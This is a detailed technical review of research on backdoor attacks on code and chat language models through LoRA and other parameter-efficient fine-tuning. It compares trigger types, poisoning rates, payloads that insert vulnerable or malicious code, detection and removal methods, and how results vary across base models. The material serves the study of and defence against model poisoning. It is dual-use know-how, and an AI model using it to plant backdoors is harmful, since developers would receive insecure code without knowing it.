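Backdoor attacks through LoRA remained less successful than those through full fine-tuning, even with more poisoned data. In BadNet attacks on film reviews, the success rate for full fine-tuning was close to 100 percent once poisoned examples exceeded 250, while LoRA reached only 54.6 percent with 1,500.

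When the attacker could change the labels, LoRA did better but still trailed full fine-tuning. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 60.8 percent on film reviews, 89.2 percent on customer reviews and 78.3 percent on news, against 98.6 to 100 percent for full fine-tuning. On generation tasks, LoRA's ASR was 84.0 percent for summaries and 61.4 percent for mathematical reasoning. Zhao and colleagues give no results for full fine-tuning on those two tasks, and none of their data was code.

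These results are good evidence that LoRA can resist a backdoor under the conditions tested, but weaker evidence for the theoretical explanation. The inequality concerns the total information about the label. In all twelve comparisons in the table, the LoRA model was more accurate on clean inputs than the fully fine-tuned one, so its representation did not obviously contain less of that information. The results show only that the LoRA model learned less about the trigger.

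The remedy also shows that the adapter was large enough to learn the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues use a small model, backdoored by full fine-tuning, to guide the adapter's training. The attack success rate then exceeded 86 percent in every test on the two review datasets, across four attacks and four base models. The difficulty must therefore have been in getting ordinary training to find the backdoor.

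### What low rank does to the gradients

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, offer a more detailed explanation of why LoRA might resist backdoors. They start from the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of a model's output $F$ for two inputs:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla F(x)^{\top}\nabla F(x').$$

If the kernel is zero, a small training step on one input leaves the output for the other unchanged. For an infinitely wide network, theory shows that the kernel stays constant during training, so the starting weights determine it. Liang and colleagues first assume that full fine-tuning and LoRA differ in only one layer, and later extend the result to all the linear layers. If $x$ and $x'$ are now the vectors that enter that layer, the difference between the two kernels there is

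$$K_{\text{LoRA}}-K_{\text{full}}=x^{\top}(A^{\top}A-I)\,x'.$$

LoRA usually starts with a random $A$ and sets $B$ to zero, so at first only $B$ receives a gradient, and it sees the input only through $A$. With 1,024 inputs and a rank of 8, $A^{\top}A$ has 8 nonzero eigenvalues and 1,016 that are zero. If two inputs differ only in those 1,016 directions, the adapter can't distinguish them at the start. (The theorem as printed assigns these eigenvalues to $A^{\top}A-I$, but they belong to $A^{\top}A$. The conclusion is unaffected.)

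A two-dimensional example shows why this could hinder a backdoor. Let the clean input be $(1,0)$ and the triggered input $(0,1)$. Their inner product is zero, so full fine-tuning can teach this layer a new response to one without changing its response to the other. Suppose instead that a rank-1 adapter starts with $A=(0.6,\,0.8)$. It maps the inputs to 0.6 and 0.8, whose product is 0.48, so training on the triggered input also changes the layer's response to the clean one.

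Liang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts labels to make the model worse at everything. A backdoor requires the gradients from clean and triggered examples to be nearly independent, so that the model can learn the payload and still do its task. Untargeted poisoning does the most damage when the gradients from corrupted examples align with those from clean ones. Because LoRA leaves less room to keep gradients independent, Liang and colleagues expect it to be more resistant to backdoors than full fine-tuning is, but less resistant to untargeted poisoning.

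They also compute two measures of complexity from the kernel's eigenvalues and prove that both are lower for LoRA when the rank and the initial variance of $A$ are small enough. They take this as a sign of greater general robustness. They still expect LoRA to be more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, because it may oversimplify the task. The theorem alone therefore doesn't predict which attacks LoRA will resist. They acknowledge that the weakness to untargeted poisoning may not appear if the model is far larger than the task requires.

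The main experiments used BERT-large, an older language model, on six binary text classification tasks. For the backdoor, Liang and colleagues added a trigger to some examples and set their labels to the target class, so some labels were wrong. On triggered inputs, LoRA performed up to 30 percent better than full fine-tuning on two tasks, including film reviews, and about the same on one. With randomly flipped labels, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the poisoning rate rose.

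Raising the rank from 4 to 512 weakened LoRA's resistance to the backdoor and improved its resistance to flipped labels. Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest rank that still works for the task if backdoors are the main concern. However, the effect of rank is hard to isolate because they trained low-rank adapters at ten times the learning rate they used for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning.

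The prediction about the starting variance of $A$ held only partly. A smaller variance improved resistance to backdoors but had almost no effect on untargeted poisoning. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because $A$ changes during real training, while the kernel theory treats it as fixed. This simplification also matters for backdoors, because once $B$ is no longer zero, $A$ also receives a gradient and can turn towards the trigger. In the example above, $A$ could move from $(0.6,\,0.8)$ to $(0,\,1)$, after which the adapter would no longer respond to the clean input.

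### Why some PEFT backdoors still work

These arguments don't show that PEFT generally ties triggers to targets less well than full fine-tuning. In Jiang and colleagues' text-completion tests, prefix tuning produced the stronger backdoor, and Liu and colleagues' LoRA adapters also learned their backdoors.

Both theories compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Neither claims that low-rank adapters are immune to backdoors or gives a poisoning rate below which an attack must fail. A LoRA backdoor that succeeds at a low poisoning rate would therefore not contradict either theory, since an adapter can be easy to poison even if it is harder to poison than a whole model.

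Differences in the data could explain much of the remaining conflict. The information-bottleneck argument fits best when poisoned examples have correct labels, because the trigger then adds little to what the text already reveals. In Jiang and colleagues' data, an unrelated medical passage replaced the normal output, so only the trigger could predict it. Poisoned code is usually closer to this second case. If similar requests receive secure code without the trigger and vulnerable code with it, the trigger helps predict which kind of code follows.

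Attack success also depends on the base model. On the same dataset, BadNet's ASR under LoRA was 15.5 percent on OPT and 64.6 percent on LLaMA. The information-bottleneck argument is based on the number of trainable parameters and has no term for how well the frozen model already represents the trigger, which the prefix formula suggests is crucial. The kernel analysis does depend on the input vectors, but its general theorem doesn't predict how far apart triggered and clean code will be in a given model.

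Training conditions can also affect the result. Both studies compare the methods at selected learning rates and amounts of data, but an attacker who publishes an adapter can change those settings, add poisoned examples and keep training until the backdoor works.

Code generation adds a difficulty missing from the classification experiments, because a generated payload has many tokens, each adding a term to the loss, whereas a classifier chooses only one label. The trigger may matter mainly at the few tokens where vulnerable code differs from secure code. Once the model has written the name of an insecure function, the rest of the call may follow from ordinary programming habits. A backdoor could therefore be easier to learn than the payload's length suggests, although those few tokens come at different places in different programs.

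No theorem yet predicts the ASR or the false trigger rate for a real pretrained code model from the adapter's size and the number of poisoned examples. The universal-approximation results prove that suitable prefixes exist for certain models, but not that training finds them. The kernel analysis describes the start of training in an idealised network and does not show whether a model with the finished adapter will write a working program with a particular flaw.

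## How the choice of trigger limits the attack

An adapter can respond to a trigger only if the frozen base model represents triggered code differently from ordinary code, and the size of that difference depends on the trigger. The trigger must also leave the program working, appear in the victim's input, and be absent from most other people's input.

### What each kind of trigger requires

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* requires that a program still compile and behave as before once the trigger is inserted, and that the trigger be rare in natural code. Automated checks and tests may catch a program that doesn't compile or whose behavior has changed. If the trigger is common, ordinary programs will activate the backdoor.

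| Trigger | What must hold for the program to run as before | Who puts it into the input |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | It must follow the language's comment syntax | The attacker, or a developer who happens to write the same comment |
| Dead code | It must be valid where it stands, and nothing it contains may take effect | Almost always the attacker |
| Renaming | Every reference to the old name must change, and the new name must not clash with another | The attacker, or a developer with the same naming habits |
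| Rewritten constant | The new expression must have the same value as the old number | Usually the attacker |
| Input-specific change | Each altered program must meet the relevant conditions above | The attacker, who has to generate a new change for each input |
| Coding style | The new layout must respect the language's rules, such as Python's rules on indentation | The developer's own formatting software |

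Renaming a function is easy in a training set of isolated functions, because the attacker only has to change the name inside each one. But in a working project, the program will fail if other files still call the function by its old name.

Input-specific triggers are harder for a person to spot because no two are alike. Wang and colleagues made theirs by having a code model fill a gap in each program with a plausible line, then turning that line into a comment. This limits the attacker, because someone has to alter the file before the backdoored model reads it. An attacker who uses a coding style as the trigger doesn't need that access, because many developers run a formatter automatically.

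### Comments and structural changes in one small model

A July 2026 preprint compares comments with structural changes as triggers for LoRA backdoors. The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen-350M, a Python model with 350 million weights, on 17,715 functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code from GitHub. They trained only rank-16 adapters, attached to four matrices in each of the model's 20 layers. Each run took about 14 minutes on one graphics card. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and it gives the total number of models as 61, although its itemised list adds up to 51.

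Three of the eight triggers were comments a developer might plausibly write: a note about a security review, a note about performance and an instruction to a type checker. The other five changed the code itself by renaming a variable, renaming a function, rewriting a number as a sum, adding an assertion that always holds or adding a block that never runs. The payload was one of three fixed lines of malicious code, which the researchers inserted at a random point in the function. This kind of payload is probably easy to learn.

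One set of models learned the three comments together, and another learned the five structural triggers together:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | Comments: ASR | Comments: false trigger rate | Structural: ASR | Structural: false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 177 | 82.8% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 885 | 90.7% | 2.0% | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 1,771 | 90.7% | 7.5% | 47.0% | 27.5% |
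| 20% | 3,543 | 90.8% | 16.5% | 71.2% | 28.0% |

At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, a comment trigger raised the chance that the model would produce the payload by almost 89 percentage points over a clean prompt, while a structural trigger raised it by 13.5 points. Poisoning more than 5 percent of the data did not make comment triggers more effective, but it did increase false triggers. Each false trigger rate was measured on 200 clean prompts, so a rate of 2.0 percent represents four prompts, and the true rate could be more than twice as high.

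The researchers also measured whether each trigger produced its own payload or another trigger's. Let $R_{ij}$ be the share of inputs with trigger $i$ whose output contains the payload assigned to trigger $j$. Their Trigger Specificity Index is

$$\mathrm{TSI}=\frac{\text{mean of } R_{ij} \text{ over } i=j}{\text{mean of } R_{ij} \text{ over } i\neq j}.$$

For comment triggers at 5 percent poisoning, the two means were 89.3 and 0.33 percent, giving an index of about 268. For structural triggers, they were 29.2 and 23.4 percent, giving an index of 1.25. The researchers conclude that the model learned a separate association for each comment, but that for structural triggers it learned only a general association between unusual code and malicious output.

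The two index values are not on the same scale. Five structural triggers shared three payloads, so four of the twenty comparisons between different triggers tested for a payload that was correct for both. As a result, a model that never confused two triggers would score 5 on the structural index, while the comment index has no upper limit. Sharing payloads slightly overstates the model's confusion, although the researchers say it makes their measure conservative. If the payloads in those four comparisons appeared at the average rate for correct payloads, leaving the comparisons out would raise the structural index only to about 1.33.

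### Whether structural triggers interfere with one another

When the researchers trained a separate model on each structural trigger at 5 percent poisoning, the mean ASR was 52.1 percent, compared with 31.0 percent in the shared model. They attribute the gap to interference, meaning that the five triggers competed for the adapter's limited capacity. But each separate model also had 885 poisoned examples of its trigger, while the shared model had the same total split among five triggers, or about 177 each.

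The other poisoning rates allow a fairer comparison:

| Examples of each structural trigger | Triggers in the model | Poisoning rate | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | One | 1% | 4.1% |
| About 177 | Five | 5% | 31.0% |
| 885 | One | 5% | 52.1% |
| About 709 | Five | 20% | 71.2% |

With the same number of examples per trigger, the shared model had the higher ASR. It also did better at the larger budgets, despite having fewer examples of each trigger. Interference would produce the opposite result, but this does not prove that the triggers helped one another. The shared models saw far more payloads in total, so some of their extra successes may reflect a greater tendency to write the payload even without a trigger. To test for interference, the researchers would have to keep the number of examples of one trigger constant, add the others, and measure both ASR and false triggers.

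Under these training conditions, this model learned comment triggers much more easily than a structural trigger, even with fewer examples of each comment. At 1 percent poisoning, each of the three comments had at most 59 examples, yet their mean ASR was 82.8 percent. A structural trigger used alone had three times as many examples and reached 4.1 percent.

### Whether the model reacts to any unusual code

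To check their explanation, the researchers gave each single-trigger model all five structural triggers and recorded how often it produced any payload. The table below compares the results with the same models' ASR in the main experiment at 5 percent poisoning.

| Trigger in training | ASR in the main experiment | Own trigger in the cross-trigger test | The other four triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
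| Renamed variable | 58.0% | 58% | 42–50% |
| Renamed function | 55.5% | 5% | 0–7% |
| Rewritten number | 40.0% | 45% | 45–49% |
| Assertion | 66.5% | 63% | 47–55% |
| Block that never runs | 40.5% | 46% | 35–55% |

Four of the models often produced a payload in response to triggers they had never seen. The researchers treat this as their main evidence that the models react to abnormal code, because they expect a false trigger rate of only 0.5 to 2 percent, based on the rates for comments at 1 and 5 percent poisoning. However, the shared structural model produced payloads on 17.5 percent of clean prompts, and the preprint gives no clean-prompt results for the single-trigger models.

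Without those results, the figures have two possible explanations. The model trained on rewritten numbers might recognise unusual code of any kind, or it might insert the payload in nearly half of all functions, including clean ones. The assertion and renamed-variable models responded somewhat more to their own triggers than to the others, so they had at least learned something specific.

How the researchers poisoned the data may also have contributed. Only 17 percent of the functions contained a number they could rewrite, and the preprint does not explain what happened when they selected a function without one for poisoning. If they inserted the payload anyway, they trained the model to produce it without a trigger.

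The results for the renamed-function model are also puzzling. Its ASR on its own trigger was 55.5 percent in the main experiment but 5 percent in the cross-trigger test, a much larger difference than the two or three points that the researchers expect between runs. They interpret the model's failure to respond to other triggers as a sign that a changed function name is unusually distinctive, but in that test the model hardly responded to its own trigger either.

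### How exact a comment has to be

The comment backdoors sometimes responded to wording that was not in the training data. The researchers rewrote each comment as an ordinary English sentence and gave these sentences to models trained only on the original comments. With one trigger per model and a 5 percent poisoning rate, the payload appeared for 14.5 to 22 percent of the paraphrases.

In models with all three comments, the rate for paraphrases rose from 7.7 percent at 1 percent poisoning to 18.7, 21.5 and 33.5 percent at the higher poisoning rates. The researchers suggest that more poisoned examples led the model to learn a more abstract form of the trigger. But false triggers rose too, and subtracting their rates in the first table leaves differences of 7.2, 16.7, 14.0 and 17.0 percentage points. These show little sign of growing abstraction above 5 percent poisoning. The correction is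 rough because the false trigger rates may come from models also trained on paraphrases. The researchers also did not test unrelated comments in the same place, which might have produced some payloads too.

Another test suggests that the comment backdoors were sensitive to how the trigger appeared in the prompt. When the researchers inserted the comments differently, the ASR fell from about 90 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. They dismiss the low figures as an artefact of the experiment, but this sensitivity could seriously limit an attacker, since a developer may not put a comment where comments appeared in the training data.

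### Where the backdoor sits, and what removing it involves

To find out which parts of the adapter had changed, the researchers trained a clean adapter and compared it with the poisoned ones. For each adapted matrix they calculated

$$D=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,(B_pA_p-B_cA_c),\qquad \|D\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}^2},$$

where $p$ marks the poisoned adapter and $c$ the clean one. The second quantity, the Frobenius norm, measures the total size of the difference.

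For comment triggers, the ten largest differences from the clean adapter were in the output matrices of the attention layers, mostly in the upper half of the model. For structural triggers, the twenty largest were all in matrices that lead into the feed-forward blocks. This fits the idea that attention carries information from a comment to later code, while the feed-forward blocks respond to local patterns. However, the norm of the difference tends to be larger for larger matrices, and the feed-forward ones have four times as many entries. The researchers also had only one clean adapter, so they could not show how much two clean adapters would differ.

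A second test is harder to interpret. The researchers removed the output of one feed-forward block at a time and counted a layer as important if the ASR fell by more than five points. Between 11 and 13 layers qualified for each comment trigger, and between 8 and 19 for each structural trigger. Each test used only 40 prompts, so three fewer successful attacks were enough for a layer to qualify. Removing the first block eliminated the comment backdoors, but it may also have stopped the model from writing sensible code, which the researchers did not check.

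They then replaced the matrices that had changed most with their clean versions. With the three comments at 5 percent poisoning, this had the following effect:

| Matrices restored, out of 80 | Security comment | Performance comment | Type-checker comment | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 93.5% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% | Not reported |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

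Restoring ten matrices almost eliminated the backdoor without worsening the model's predictions on clean code. For the structural triggers, restoring five was enough, so the researchers describe those backdoors as more fragile. But the feed-forward matrices have larger adapters, and five of these adapters contain about 410,000 parameters, compared with about 328,000 in ten adapters for attention outputs. The structural backdoors were also much weaker to begin with.

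When the researchers removed the adapters from four whole layers, the attack success rate fell below 5 percent for every comment trigger. For the structural triggers, it reached zero after five layers. This gives little reason to think that comment backdoors are harder to remove than structural ones.

The restoration method is also hard to use in practice because it ranks matrices by how much they differ from a clean adapter trained on the same task, and somebody who downloads a suspicious adapter usually doesn't have one. A finer method, which removed up to 16 of the main components of the difference in a single matrix, did not measurably reduce the ASR, perhaps because the other matrices still carried enough of the backdoor.

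All these results come from one small model and one programming language. Only 25 percent of the clean model's outputs were valid Python, so the finding that poisoning did not reduce code quality may not apply to models people use for serious work.

### Length, rarity and the number of examples

In other experiments, models learned structural triggers from far fewer examples. Wang and colleagues, who apparently used full fine-tuning, tested three triggers on three small code-summarisation models: the same line of dead code in every poisoned example, dead code assembled from a small set of options, and the model-generated comment.

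With ten poisoned examples among 10,000, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 80 percent in every combination of model and trigger except one. In most cases, the ASR rose from zero to more than 80 percent as the number of poisoned examples increased from three to nine. With more than fifty, it always exceeded 95 percent. In two of the models, the false trigger rate stayed below 0.2 percent as long as the poisoning rate was under 1 percent.

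Triggers that varied between examples were harder for the model to learn. At low poisoning rates, the line that was identical in every example had the highest attack success rate, followed by the assembled dead code and then the generated comments. The generated comments also had the most false triggers, because they were designed to resemble ordinary code and so were more likely to match it by accident. They may have worked best in the model that wrote them. With twenty poisoned examples among 300,000, their attack success rate was 49.3 percent on CodeT5+, which had generated them, and less than 2 percent on the related CodeT5.

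To study trigger length, Wang and colleagues added between one and ten words to a line of dead code. At a poisoning rate of 0.05 percent, the mean ASR on CodeT5+ was 2.4 percent with one to five extra words and 29.6 percent with six to ten. Adding a single word made no clear difference.

They also changed one word in the trigger while keeping the rest constant. Rarer words tended to give a higher ASR, but the correlations were weak, ranging from −0.11 to −0.40, and the weakest was not statistically significant. Even the strongest accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation in ASR. Symbols that never appeared in the training data were more reliable. Their ASR was above average in 17 of 18 tests, and they caused no false triggers in 16, but a reviewer would be more likely to notice them.

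In the LoRA study, the structural triggers used more common words and symbols than the comments did, and they worked less well. This is the order Wang and colleagues' results would suggest, but the LoRA researchers take it to mean that frequency does not predict how easily a model learns a trigger. With eight triggers of different kinds, the effect of rarity can't be separated from the effect of the kind of trigger.

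Batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, strongly affected the ASR in Wang and colleagues' experiments. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the mean ASR fell from more than 80 percent with a batch size of 1 to less than 5 percent with 32. Larger batches mix each poisoned example with more clean ones, but they also reduce the number of updates over the same ten passes through the data. One of the three models had clearly not learned its normal task at a batch size of 32, since its BLEU score was 2.7, compared with 18.3 for the clean model in the standard set-up. Part of the fall in ASR may therefore be due to too little training.

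Batch size had a smaller effect in the LoRA experiments. With comment triggers at 1 percent poisoning, increasing it from 4 to 32 lowered the attack success rate from 81.7 to 68.3 percent. At 5 percent poisoning, the increase made no difference.

More training does not always help the attacker either. With five poisoned examples among 10,000, Wang and colleagues' most successful model had an ASR above 90 percent after four passes through the data and about 25 percent after ten. They suggest that the model had begun to memorise the five programs instead of learning the trigger they shared.

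*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* is more comparable to the LoRA study because it also tests dead code, renaming and rewritten constants. One experiment trained a CodeBERT-based model, apparently updating all its parameters, to repair Java programs. Poisoning about 140 randomly chosen examples out of 46,680 was enough for an ASR of 87 to 98 percent, depending on the trigger, whereas the LoRA models averaged 4.1 percent with 177 poisoned examples. With about 93 poisoned examples, the repair model's ASR was between 48 and 73 percent, and repeated runs differed widely.

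Models can therefore learn structural triggers well. The low figures in the LoRA study might come from low-rank training, but the base model, task and training settings also differed. The hardest trigger also changed with the task. It was rewritten constants in two classification tasks and varied dead code in program repair.

### Formatting as a trigger

*Poison with Style*, a peer-reviewed paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a trigger that the victim supplies. An automatic formatter sets line breaks, indentation and the layout of long expressions without changing what the program does. A backdoored model can respond to one formatter's style, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the victim's files.

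The main experiments used rank-32 LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code model with 32 billion weights. Before poisoning, formatting had little effect on how the model completed a function. The researchers therefore trained it to recognise several styles before teaching it to write vulnerable code in response to one of them. Without this first stage, the backdoor was weaker on real programs in four of the five cases and had more false triggers in all five.

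The paper's headline ASR of 95 percent is for one type of vulnerability, improper checking of input, in programs that a code model had generated for the experiment. Results on real programs were mixed:

| Vulnerability | Generated programs, trigger style | Relevant real programs, trigger style | Relevant real programs, unformatted | Random real programs, trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input checking | 94.9% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
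| Access to forbidden files | 87.6% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 93.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Malicious script in a web page | 94.1% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The relevant programs already used functions or packages connected with the vulnerability. Many of the randomly chosen ones probably had no natural place for it, which would explain some of the lower rates. The 83.2 percent rate for malicious web scripts is suspicious for the same reason, because a developer would notice if the model was adding web code to programs that had no use for it.

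Clean performance fell by more than the loss reported in the paper's abstract, which is less than 5 percent on HumanEval and MBPP, another standard programming test. In the detailed results, the model poisoned with improper input checking fell from 85.4 to 80.0 percent on HumanEval and from 90.5 to 83.6 percent on MBPP. Losses across all five poisoned models averaged 6.0 percentage points on HumanEval and 7.6 on MBPP, and the model poisoned with SQL injection lost 11.6 points on HumanEval. The paper has no comparison with a model fine-tuned on similar clean data, so some of the loss may come from the fine-tuning itself.

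The tests for false triggers used only unformatted code. Many developers use a different formatter from the one that activates the backdoor, and the false trigger rate on their code could be higher because it also has a consistent style.

A comparison of five trigger styles suggests that a less distinctive trigger can make the backdoor both less effective and easier to expose. The main experiments used the most distinctive style. In the command injection tests, the backdoored model generated vulnerable code 93.0 percent of the time when this trigger was present and 24.4 percent when it was absent. With the other four styles, the rates were 80 to 85 percent with the trigger and 48 to 54 percent without it. The original model's rate on unformatted code was 18.1 percent.

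Teams also change their formatter's settings. In a smaller model, one change to the trigger style lowered the attack success rate for improper input checking from about 97 to 91 percent, and further changes lowered it more.

*Poison with Style* also compares formatting with a fixed phrase as the trigger. Formatting had a higher ASR on the generated programs for all five vulnerabilities. On random real programs with improper input checking, the ASR was 46.8 percent for formatting and 7.2 percent for the fixed phrase. The researchers suggest that a style is easier for the model to detect because it runs through the whole file. In the CodeGen experiments, however, short comments were easier to learn than changes to the code. Neither result supports a general ranking of trigger types.

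### What an attacker gives up

Triggers that models learn easily are often easy to notice. Long, identical lines of dead code and unfamiliar symbols were easy for models to learn, but they would also help a reviewer or an automatic search find the poisoned examples. Varying the trigger makes such a search harder, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments it also made the backdoor less reliable and increased the number of false triggers.

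The attacker must also choose between a trigger that occurs naturally and one that stays rare. If a share $p$ of users' inputs contains the trigger, $S$ is the attack success rate and $F$ is the false trigger rate, then the share of all outputs that contain the payload is

$$pS+(1-p)F.$$

For improper input checking in relevant real programs, *Poison with Style* found that the backdoored model wrote vulnerable code in 90.9 percent of completions with the trigger style ($S$) and 5.8 percent without it ($F$). If 1 percent of users had the right formatter, about 6.7 percent of all completions would be vulnerable, rising to 14.3 percent if 10 percent of users had it. The original model's rate was 3.4 percent, so wider use of the trigger style would make a problem easier to detect by checking completions from many users. These estimates assume that the other users' code is unformatted.

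A rare trigger phrase avoids that problem, but the attacker has to get it into the victim's file. Schuster and colleagues' targeted attacks instead used text already in the victim's files, but the attacker had to know the target before training the model.

The 2 percent false trigger rate in the LoRA study may be misleading. The researchers chose a type-checker comment as the trigger partly because developers often use such comments, but that exact comment never appeared in their training data. If it was also missing from their clean test prompts, the rate does not measure how often developers who write the comment for ordinary reasons would receive malicious code.

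When the trigger is a formatting style, the equivalent number is the share of developers who use that style. *Poison with Style* reports that 68 percent of the most popular Python projects on GitHub require contributors to follow some code style, but it doesn't report how many require the style that activates the backdoor.

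## How results depend on the model and the tuning method

The same trigger and poisoned examples can produce a strong backdoor in one model and almost none in another. An adapter file works only with a base model of the right shape, which limits how far an attacker can spread it. A poisoned dataset doesn't have this limit because developers can train any model on it.

### Why an adapter fits one base model

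A LoRA adapter has to match the dimensions of the frozen matrix it modifies. In CodeGen 350M, every layer works with vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a rank-16 adapter for the attention output has an $A$ with 16 rows and 1,024 columns. CodeGen 2.7B uses vectors of 2,560 numbers, which that $A$ can't multiply. The larger model also has 32 layers instead of 20, so 12 would have no adapter. A prefix has the same problem because it stores keys and values of a fixed length for a fixed number of layers. SVEN's method worked on InCoder and SantaCoder as well as CodeGen, but each model needed its own prefixes.

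An adapter trained on one model may fail on another, even if their weight matrices have the same shapes. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has $A=(0,1)$, and the base model represents a triggered input as $(0,1)$ and a clean one as $(1,0)$. The adapter then acts only on the triggered input. Now take a second model that computes the same function but stores the two numbers in the opposite order. The adapter loads without an error, but it now acts only on the clean input. Separately trained models don't generally store information in the same order, so an adapter moved between them will probably add something close to noise.

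A later version of the same model is a more promising target. If further training changes a layer's input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the adapter's contribution becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B(Ax+A\delta).$$

If $A\delta$ is small, the backdoor receives nearly the same signal, although the later layers that carry the signal have also changed. In the early version of *LoRATK*, moving two adapters from Llama-2-7B to its chat version lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of both, one of them sharply. Both adapters had ordinary text payloads, and two adapters on one pair of models are too few to determine how well a code backdoor would survive an update.

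### Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

Most current code models are decoder-only. They process the prompt and the answer as one sequence, in which each token can use only what came before it. In an encoder-decoder model, an encoder first processes the whole input, and each token can use information from both sides. A separate decoder then writes the output using the encoder's result. A trigger at the end of a file can therefore change how an encoder represents the beginning of the file, which is impossible in a decoder-only model. An attacker who trains an adapter for an encoder-decoder model must also choose whether to attach it to the encoder, the decoder or both.

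There is little direct evidence about which design is easier to backdoor. Jiang and colleagues tested prefix tuning on one model of each kind, T5-small and GPT-2, but gave them different tasks and data.

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) found in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* that an attack's success depended on the model's architecture. They trained three models to turn English descriptions into Python and replaced up to about 6 percent of the secure training programs with insecure equivalents. With less than about 3 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded roughly 12 to 41 percent of the time on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and 6 to 9 percent on an older network called Seq2Seq. The kind of vulnerability did not significantly affect the success rate.

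This was data poisoning without a trigger. The descriptions stayed the same, and the models learned to write insecure code for any request similar to the poisoned ones. Cotroneo and colleagues trained all of Seq2Seq's weights from scratch. They fine-tuned the other two models, probably updating all their weights, as is usual for models of that size.

The experiment doesn't compare encoder-decoder with decoder-only models either. In *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (2024), Seq2Seq has a recurrent encoder and decoder, while the CodeBERT system joins a pre-trained encoder to a new transformer decoder. Seq2Seq differs from the others in its architecture and its lack of pre-training, and either could account for its lower success rate. The paper proposes poisoning pre-training and fine-tuning separately, which could help to tell these explanations apart.

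### Five code models with the same poisoned data

*A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (Wu and Sang, 2024) offers a better-controlled comparison. Wu and Sang fine-tuned five then-current code models on 17,997 Python examples, using QLoRA with the base weights stored at 8 bits. The trigger was a sentence in which the user admits they can't program, and the payload was malicious code placed before an otherwise normal answer. Within each test, the models received the same data, trigger and poisoning rate.

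In the table, "problems solved" is the share of HumanEval problems that each model solved in one attempt after training on unpoisoned data. The first figure is without the trigger sentence and the second is with it.

| Model | Problems solved, without / with trigger | ASR, 38-character payload | ASR, 288 characters | ASR, 732 characters | ASR at 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 57.3% / 4.3% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 70.7% | 57.7% |
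| Code Llama 7B | 37.2% / 4.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36.0% / 17.7% | 99.4% | 91.5% | 93.3% | 3.7% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 48.2% / 30.5% | 75.0% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 6.7% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 29.9% / 23.2% | 27.4% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 0% |

The three columns for payload length show results at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, or about 900 examples. The last column shows results with about 180 examples and a different payload, which searched the victim's computer for training data and poisoned it.

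The first column may help to explain the others. Even before any poisoning, the trigger sentence cut the number of problems solved by about 90 percent in DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama, but by only 22 percent in StarCoder2 3B. The two most affected models were also the easiest to backdoor at 1 percent poisoning, and the least affected was the hardest at both rates. This fits the theory that an adapter depends on how the frozen model already represents the trigger. Wu and Sang don't discuss the pattern, and five models are too few to establish it. The trigger sentence came at the end of the prompt, so it may also have disrupted the format that some models expected.

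Longer payloads were generally harder to teach, as expected, since the model has to reproduce more code. Wu and Sang place the decline at about 300 characters, but most of the decline for StarCoder2 3B and 15B had already happened by 288 characters, and Code Llama showed none. Payloads of different lengths also performed different malicious operations, so length alone may not explain the effect.

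At higher poisoning rates, the differences between models almost disappeared. Wu and Sang poisoned 20 percent of the data for each trigger in three of the models, and the mean ASR was at least 99.4 percent whether the model learned one trigger or five. The ASR varied more when they trained on two versions of the trigger sentence and tested on five new ones: it was 63.7 percent for StarCoder2 3B, 71.1 percent for StarCoder2 15B and 98.9 percent for DeepSeek-Coder. Training on ten versions raised these rates to 94.0, 85.9 and 100 percent.

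Wu and Sang also describe an attack that needs only 50 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent. At that rate, the backdoor worked 4.3 percent of the time in DeepSeek-Coder and never in the other four models. None of the models produced the payload on the 164 problems without the trigger, but with a test that small, the actual rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 1.8 percent.

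### Models of similar size in ELBA-Bench

In ELBA-Bench, Liu and colleagues tested PEFT backdoors on general chat models, and the results also differed greatly between models. One task used 700 requests for Python code, 140 of them poisoned. The payload was a fixed, harmless line that prints a message. The table gives the ASR for five types of trigger.

| Model | Single word | Optimised word | Two separate words | Short phrase | Two sentences |
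|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.0% | 73.3% | 96.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.7% | 86.3% | 94.3% | 93.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.0% | 82.7% | 93.3% | 92.0% | 66.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7% | 45.0% | 65.0% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Baichuan-7B | 16.0% | 10.3% | 44.3% | 7.3% | 71.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 8.4% | 12.7% | 87.3% | 22.7% | 14.3% |
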